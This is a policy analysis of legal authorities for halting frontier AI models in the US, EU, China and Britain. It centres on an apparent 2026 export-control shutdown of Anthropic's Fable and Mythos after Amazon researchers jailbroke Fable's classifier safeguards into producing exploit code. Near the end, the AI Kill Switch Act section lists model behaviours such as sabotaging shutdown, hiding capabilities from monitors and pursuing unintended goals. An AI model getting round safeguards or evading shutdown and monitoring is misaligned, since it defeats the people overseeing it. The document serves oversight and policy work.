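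The Supreme Court also limited the statute in February 2026, when it ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA did not let the president impose tariffs. The government had relied on the power to "regulate" imports, and the majority held that this did not include the power to tax them. An order to cut off a model would instead rest on words such as "block" and "prohibit", which describe the act far better, so the ruling leaves ordinary blocking orders in place. But it makes the law a riskier basis for any unusual measure that Congress did not name, such as charging a developer for permission to keep operating.

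### The Defense Production Act and section 706

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to make industry supply what the military needed, and has since widened the meaning of "national defense" to cover many other emergencies. Title I lets the government allocate "materials, services, and facilities" and require companies to put certain contracts ahead of others. Congress must renew the act periodically, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

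LawAI describes two ways officials might use the Defense Production Act to restrain AI development. They could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety conditions, or order a company to put other work ahead of developing a dangerous model. Either would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Officials have traditionally used the priority power to get more of a product, as they did with masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

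President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used section 705 of the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Critics of the order had argued that the act was about production, not restriction. LawAI considers that argument legally dubious, at least against a reporting duty. The argument is stronger against a shutdown, because a reporting duty lets a company continue its work. The reporting power could still help before an emergency, since officials cannot order a halt to a training run they do not know about.

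Section 708 may be more practical. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under those agreements. LawAI suggests that AI companies could use such an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities or to pause large training runs. The antitrust defence would remove one reason for willing companies to hesitate, but the agreement would not stop a company that refused to join.

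Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close or take control of wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or threat of war, though the government must compensate their owners. This might cut a data centre's network links, but the machines inside could keep running, and other customers would lose their connections too. A separate clause on radio applies in more kinds of emergency, including a "public peril or disaster". It covers radio stations and devices suitable as long-range navigational aids, a description that doesn't naturally fit an AI server. LawAI ranks section 706 among the less promising authorities for overseeing AI.

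LawAI asked whether the government could build a complete licensing system from these laws, and its short answer was no. A single emergency order is a more modest goal. American officials could probably block some transfers and cut off some foreign customers quickly, but none of the four statutes clearly allows them to order an American company to stop serving a model to everyone.

### What the June 2026 order and the SI Force require

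President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), did not fill that gap. It concerns models with advanced hacking abilities, and it gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of those abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

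Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order disclaims any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can skip the process without violating the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the danger.

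The White House presented the finished framework to leading companies on 4 August. Those at the meeting agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported, but the administration did not plan to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who could read it. The NSA wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), but its deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

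Some critics think the word "voluntary" is misleading. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the June order against Anthropic showed other developers what could happen if they refused to cooperate. Two weeks after that order, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of launching it openly as planned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

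The timing supports the argument, but it does not show whether OpenAI acted out of fear, a wish to keep good relations, or concern about the model. Paulson put similar pressure on Wells Fargo to accept public capital in October 2008. A company is more likely to agree to a request when the official making it also has a formal power to use. The company may then comply without testing in court whether that power would have covered the case.

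On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that its measures could later become law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as telling companies to police themselves.

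Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies among the groups the SI Force will consult. A president cannot give such a body power over private companies unless a statute authorises it, so stopping a release would still require an agency to issue an order under a law such as the Export Control Reform Act.

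State laws do not give officials the power to stop an AI model or its computing either. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington policy institute CSIS, found that newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York had all dropped the shutdown requirement. The laws that passed mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. California's S.B. 53 requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials could therefore learn of an emergency quickly, but they would need a different law to act on it.

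### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act comes much closer to a withdrawal power. It lets the Commission, the EU's executive body, request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request that the provider comply with its duties under the act, or take measures to reduce a serious and substantiated risk found in an evaluation. The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers, a year after the duties on model providers began.

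The Commission normally takes several steps before requesting that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Its AI Office first asks the provider for documents. If these do not settle the matter, or if independent experts on the act's scientific panel have warned of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it, including its source code. It may then open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding.

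A provider that ignores a Commission "request" under Article 93 of the AI Act faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has a right to be heard, normally with at least ten working days to respond, but in urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards. This exception comes from the EU's general rules on product safety checks, which the AI Act adopts for these cases. The exception gives Article 93 some of the speed of an emergency authority, although the act sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and no automatic expiry for a model's withdrawal.

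The Commission can also learn of incidents through company reports. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, companies promise to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. An incident that spreads within hours could be over before the first report is due.

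Article 93 has limited reach because it is market law. A model used only for research and development before it goes on the market generally falls outside the act, so the Commission could not use the article to stop a dangerous training run. A withdrawal would take the model off the European market, but the provider could still run it elsewhere. It is also somewhat unclear what withdrawing or recalling a model means, because the act defines those terms for AI systems, such as finished applications, but not for the models underneath them.

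### China's four phases

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Officials have used this scheme for natural disasters, serious accidents and public health incidents. In February 2025, the national emergency plan listed AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the risks to monitor and prevent.

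The national standards committee TC260 then issued a guideline in September 2025 that applies the four phases to generative AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that the guideline sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under the guideline, providers should plan for incidents and monitor their models' inputs and outputs, automatically if possible. When an incident begins, they should contain it quickly, and afterwards they should assess their own response. The guideline does not itself create a new power to switch off a model.

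Chinese officials would find that power in other rules. The 2023 measures on generative AI services require many public-facing providers to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Regulators can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. During some kinds of emergency, the Emergency Response Law also lets governments restrict the use of equipment, close premises and halt business activity that could make the harm worse. These powers could plausibly cover a data centre. The Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet.

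On paper, Chinese officials have more ways to stop an AI service than American officials do, and using them requires less creative interpretation of the law. But most of China's AI rules concern prohibited content and ordinary security failures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* finds that mechanisms to prepare for catastrophic risks remain underdeveloped, and recommends requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance how they will respond. Officials with broad power to suspend a service will still struggle to use it well if nobody has measured what the model can do.

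### Britain's general emergency statute

Unlike the narrow American laws, Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary regulations for almost any serious emergency. The government can use it when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when a war or terrorist attack threatens serious damage to security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to energy supplies, money, transport, communications or health services. A cyberattack by AI agents on hospitals or the power grid could easily qualify.

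The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them if going through the King would cause serious delay. They can be made only if the need is urgent and existing laws would be too slow or might be too weak to meet it. The regulations can prohibit specified activities, let the government take over property, and change other statutes. Ministers could in principle use them to order a company to withdraw a model, or a data centre to disconnect a customer. The measures must be proportionate and compatible with human rights law.

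Ministers must put emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act before Parliament as soon as practicable, and the regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. Approved regulations expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. These limits are much shorter than the one-year period in the Northern Rock act. The Civil Contingencies Act's high threshold has discouraged ministers from using it, and they did not do so even during the COVID-19 pandemic, for which Parliament passed separate legislation.

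The act would therefore suit a disaster already under way better than a warning from a laboratory. Ministers can use it when an emergency is "about to occur", but they might struggle to show this if a model had only behaved alarmingly in a test. Other British powers are narrower. The Treasury could freeze a foreign developer's funds under the act it used against Landsbanki, but this would not stop the model from running.

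The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and Parliament began debating it in detail in 2026. As introduced, the bill would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let ministers give regulated companies directions to protect national security. Those directions are aimed at threats to the security of a company's systems, so a minister could more readily use one to deal with a hacked data centre than with a secure one running a dangerous model.

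### Ordering a cloud company to cut off the computing

A compute suspension may be the only effective order when a developer refuses to cooperate, has lost control of its systems or is using a model it has never released. Officials would then need to send the order to whoever runs the machines. Large developers own some of their data centres and rent capacity in others, so stopping one model may require separate orders to several companies. A cloud company may be unable to see which model a customer is running, in which case officials would have to specify which account or machines to suspend.

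In the United States, the clearest legal route depends on the customer being foreign. The president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to forbid American cloud companies to deal with a named foreign developer. In January 2021, President Trump used the same act to order the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. His order also provided for bans or conditions on certain foreign accounts that people might use for cyberattacks. Commerce proposed detailed rules in January 2024, which would also have required cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained powerful models.

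Export controls offer a second route. They forbid Americans to "support" certain foreign weapons or military intelligence work without a licence, and LawAI notes that support covers any contract or service that a person knows may assist such work. BIS can send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that a specific activity requires a licence, about support as well as exports. It could therefore require a cloud company to get a licence to serve a particular customer, even if no chip or software crossed a border, but it would have to connect that customer to one of the prohibited uses.

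For an American developer on American machines, neither route works well. Officials could try using the Defense Production Act to order the cloud company to give its capacity to someone else, which would also take the machines away from the developer. Some writers have suggested using the Act this way to give the government access to computing in a crisis. But a court might ask whether the government needed the capacity, and officials would have difficulty showing that it did if they wanted the machines to stand idle. S.B. 1047 would have placed duties on computing providers as well as developers, but the governor vetoed it.

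Article 93 of the EU AI Act applies to the model's provider, so the Commission could not use it to order an unrelated cloud company to switch off the machines. In Britain, emergency regulations could apply directly to a data centre operator. Chinese officials could probably also order an operator to act, under their rules on equipment and networks.

A government can usually order a company based on its own territory to stop a service, even if the servers are abroad, because it can punish the company at home. American sanctions generally bind an American company's foreign branches but often not its separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries, so their reach may depend on how a cloud company has structured its foreign operations. The country where the servers are might also object, particularly if its hospitals or banks used the service.

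If a foreign company owns the machines, American officials have less direct control. American export law still applies to American chips after their first sale, and moving them from one foreign country to another can require a licence. BIS could also stop further deliveries. But neither measure would switch off installed chips, and a developer with enough of them could carry on for years. For a quick suspension, American officials would need the government of the country where the machines are located to act under its own law, much as Lehman's sale to Barclays depended on a British regulator.

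## What happened when the US forced a frontier model offline?

The US government first forced a frontier model offline on 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI. The Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic an "is-informed" letter that barred foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone that night. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and no court has ruled on whether they were lawful.

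### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme in early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

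Fable was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations for dangerous requests about cybersecurity or biology and passed those to an older, weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their findings reached the government within three days of the launch.

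At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company would need a licence "until further notice" to export either model to any country or provide it to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026).

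The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed them. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that Anthropic did not ask users for their nationality, and that anyone can disguise their location with a virtual private network. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers in a lawsuit over the order.

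Lutnick apparently intended a full withdrawal. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report of a call that evening between Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. When Amodei said the order meant "we can't have the model out", Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but kept the controls on Fable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on it.

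On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos returned only to the approved American institutions, while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

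### Two accounts of the same week

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side on social media the day after the order. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises his post. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could get past the safeguards separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly".

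Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor flaws that were already public and that other companies' models could find without any jailbreak. It also said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

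Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found them too. All the models it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and agreed that it described ordinary defensive work.

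These tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not extracted anything dangerous, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could have extracted with the same technique. A safeguard that fails on a harmless task might also fail on a harmful one. The commentator thezvi suggests testing this by taking software in which Mythos has found a flaw that weaker models miss, and seeing whether someone using the jailbreak can get Fable to find it.

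Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to act has some independent support in a Politico report, cited by Bove, that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. It is less clear that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak, or had much time to fix it, since by thezvi's account officials first objected that Friday. Moussouris thought any fix would make the model worse at defensive work. The new classifier did have that effect, because it blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

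Reports also conflict on what Amazon told the government. A White House official told *Wired* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the Treasury Secretary about Fable's weaknesses, while the *Financial Times* reported that Jassy had raised broader concerns about frontier models. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked who had done the analysis, Kessler named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's model-testing office. Anthropic says that researchers from this office tested both the original and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, their view of the original safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency order.

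A source told the news site Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak. According to thezvi, *The Verge* later traced the story to a separate incident some weeks earlier.

Many observers suspected that the export controls were retaliation. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court, and in October it asked an appeals court to rehear the case, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Sacks denied any connection between the export controls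 and that dispute, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the controls. The suspicion remains unproven, though Commerce could have done more to dispel it by publishing its standard and showing that it had applied the same one to other companies' models.

### Did export law cover a hosted model?

Legal scholars disagree about how strong the government's case was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority plausible while the order was still secret. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay that appeared after Bloomberg published the letter, calls its legal backing "novel and uncertain".

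One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, 15 CFR 744.22, covers exports that could serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The Harvard essay points out that the order applied to foreign nationals from every country, and that Lutnick did not identify any military intelligence use.

The other provision, 50 USC 4817(b)(1) in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It is not limited to a few countries, but the same section requires the government to consult across agencies and give public notice before identifying such a technology. Kessler told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters did not need one. That may be true of the letters in general, but it does not explain why Commerce could skip the steps required for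 emerging technologies.

Even if Commerce could control the two models, it still had to show that a foreign user's access to them was an export. The regulations cover sending an item out of the country and the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States (a deemed export). Whether a chatbot session counts as either depends on what the government was controlling, and Rozenshtein considers the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model separately.

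The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but users of a hosted model never receive them. A control on the weights would so mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, and might have prevented some of the people who could fix the safeguards from accessing the model.

Commerce could reasonably argue that the models' answers count as technology, which the regulations define as "information necessary" to develop or use other controlled items. An answer that helped someone build hacking tools might meet that definition, and it is clearly released when the user receives it. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's order named the models, not any category of answer, and did not specify which controlled items the answers would help someone build.

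Access alone is the hardest to treat as an export. In a 2016 rule, Commerce's export bureau explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology was not a release, because it did not reveal the technology. Rozenshtein adds that export controls have not traditionally applied to software that foreigners use over the internet. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, presumably because members thought existing law did not go that far.

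The government might reply that access can give the technology away through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing the source code of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct part of the source code from the object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot session a release either.

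Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend the ban on all foreign access as a precaution. It would argue that if Fable's filters could not reliably block dangerous answers, the only way to control those answers was to stop foreigners from using the model. That argument would depend on how serious the jailbreak was, which is the main fact in dispute. It might support a letter that named particular kinds of dangerous answer and explained why filters could not stop them. Lutnick's letter did neither, so the Harvard essay is more convincing about the order as written.

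Anthropic could also argue that Fable falls under the regulations' exemption for published software, but this argument seems weaker. The Harvard essay suggests that such a widely used model might qualify. However, Anthropic never published Fable's weights, and it would struggle to argue that access to a model publishes it while also arguing that access does not release it.

Commerce's other options were no better. It could have added the models to the public control list, but the category for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025. The Harvard essay describes the sanctions statute, IEEPA, as an even weaker legal basis because it exempts informational materials.

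If the doubts are right, Anthropic could lawfully have kept answering foreign users' questions from servers in the United States. But the company complied because testing this would have risked criminal prosecution.

### The abandoned lawsuit and the inquiries in Congress

One of Anthropic's customers sued the government over the order. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June, it asked a judge in Washington to set the order aside, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

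Legion dropped the case in July, after Anthropic restored access. One of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The case ended without a ruling on the merits, so that question remains open.

Members of Congress asked many of the same questions. On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked about the factual basis for the military intelligence finding, whether Commerce had evaluated other models against the same standard, when officials first warned Anthropic, and what would persuade officials to lift the controls. They requested a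 reply by 26 June.

On 3 August a group of senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, asked several departments how a company could challenge a restriction and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days. It is unclear whether either letter received a reply.

Kessler answered only some of these questions when he testified in July. When asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he said developers now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The June framework is officially voluntary, but his answer suggests that a company that declined to take part might also receive a letter.

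### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had been able to use Fable. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* reports that British lawmakers noted hospitals, companies and researchers were using it when it went offline. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, so most lost quality and time but still had service. Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work among several suppliers and to hesitate before building the best American models into critical operations.

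The shutdown also hurt people who defend computer systems. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals, from companies including Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were very good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were improving quickly. The loss of Mythos was especially hard to justify because its users were vetted organisations that already had the hacking abilities the government feared a jailbreak of Fable would expose.

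Allied governments lost access as well. Britain's AI Security Institute, a leading tester of frontier models, was evaluating the two models when they went offline. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, reportedly asked for an exemption for British users and did not get one. A Trump administration official told the *New York Post* that exempting any country would be "completely illogical". The R Street Institute thinks the episode will encourage other countries to develop their own AI or find other suppliers. Chinese companies that publish their models' weights could gain, since Washington cannot withdraw those models.

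The order did less lasting damage to Anthropic's finances. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) barely changed its central estimate of the company's value, and Anthropic priced its IPO on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the paper forecast.

### The case for having acted

Anthropic had warned that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. In tests by the AI Security Institute, Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks used to measure hacking ability. Fable was the same model with safeguards added, so officials who heard that those safeguards had failed had reason to worry. Security researcher Peter Girnus argued, in a post quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it.

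Some people who thought the jailbreak was trivial still believed that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable when officials asked, and disputed the request later. thezvi argues that the White House needs the ability to demand a withdrawal and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found it unacceptably risky.

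The order also led Anthropic to tighten its safeguards, promise the government earlier access to its most capable models, and start working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It is hard to know whether a quiet request would have achieved as much.

Maldonado describes a gentler approach, modelled on how security researchers report software flaws. The government would have told Anthropic about the jailbreak in confidence and set a deadline for fixing it. If the fix failed, officials could have required extra safeguards on the specific ability or limited the model to vetted users before ordering a full shutdown. The partial return of Mythos on 26 June shows that Commerce could work with limited access. Sacks could answer that officials had asked for a fix first, but they gave Anthropic only an afternoon, which is little time to retrain a classifier.

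The case for acting is strongest for the first day or two, when officials could not yet know how far the jailbreak reached. It weakens after that, because testing other models for the same flaws should not have taken more than two weeks. Suspending only Fable for a short time would have given officials time to run those tests with much less disruption.

### The letter and the borrowed statutes of 2008

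Commerce's letter resembles the money market fund guarantee in that both relied on a strained reading of the law. The Treasury had to present a run on American investment funds as a threat to the dollar's exchange rate, and Commerce had to present a conversation with a chatbot as an export of the chatbot. The letter's effects were closer to those of Britain's freeze on Landsbanki, which hurt an unwilling company and angered a friendly government. But the freeze at least matched the wording of its statute, which gave it a much stronger legal basis than the letter had.

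Anthropic objected to the order but did not sue. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, it faced criminal penalties, and officials could restore its models faster than a judge could. The nine banks that accepted public capital in October 2008 made a similar calculation. An order based on doubtful legal authority can therefore go unchallenged in court even when it stops a profitable business.

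Officials explained their emergency actions more fully in 2008 than in 2026. Paulson and Bernanke explained the AIG loan to congressional leaders the same evening, and British ministers had to win Parliament's approval for the Landsbanki freeze within 28 days. In June 2026 the company received no specific reasons in writing, and the public learned the administration's case mainly from Sacks's social media post. Kessler answered questions in Congress only after Commerce had lifted the controls.

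Lutnick's order differed most from the 2008 measures in how it could end. The SEC's short-selling ban could last no more than 30 days, and the Landsbanki freeze no more than two years. Lutnick's order had no end date and set no conditions for lifting it. The letter that ended the controls reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Spencer Fane. Because those commitments extend to future models, an emergency order against two products gave Commerce lasting influence over releases that the order did not cover.

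## What would the proposed AI emergency statutes allow, and when?

Since July 2026, members of Congress have proposed several laws that would let officials stop a dangerous AI model directly, without having to treat a conversation with a chatbot as an export. None had passed by early December. The proposals differ most on timing. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government act only after a model had misbehaved or caused serious harm, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let it act on harm that officials foresee. A draft by Anthropic would make the government convince a court first.

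| Proposal | Who decides | What must exist first | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, text of 13 July | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" that has already occurred | Order any proportionate action, up to a shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act, text of 22 July | Commerce Secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
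| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Commerce Secretary | A "serious and immediate danger", in a sponsor's words | Halt a model |
| MONITOR Act, December | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No emergency, because every advanced model needs approval | Refuse to let a developer release a model |
| Anthropic's draft, October | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | Block a model |

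### The two July bills and the revised FRONTIER Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to shut them down, and would let the government order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Two days earlier, the public had learned that OpenAI's models had autonomously carried out an attack. Lieu cited that attack and the White House's actions against Anthropic and OpenAI. He argued that the government needed "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*).

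Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) the same day with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill took its core from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that preceded it by only seven weeks, according to the LessWrong forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

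The July text of the FRONTIER Act still barred states from placing new obligations on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since published a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revision, although Trahan says the two are still talking. The revised bill keeps a power to block dangerous models, but its wording may differ from that of the emergency power in section 8 of the July text.

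The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Acting after an incident

The 13 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who acts through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence but does not need their agreement. The trigger is a determination that a "covered incident" has occurred.

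Four kinds of event count as covered incidents, provided they happen outside structured testing:

- something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a model down
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
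- developers lose control of a model, which the bill defines as the model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The Secretary could not issue an order based only on a foreseen harm. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a released model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. Many people could die, but nobody has tried it yet, and the model has not resisted or deceived anyone. The Secretary could not order the company to withdraw the model. Another provision of the bill has the Secretary consider requiring developers to prepare milder measures for a "credible risk" of an incident, but that language does not extend to the power to issue orders.

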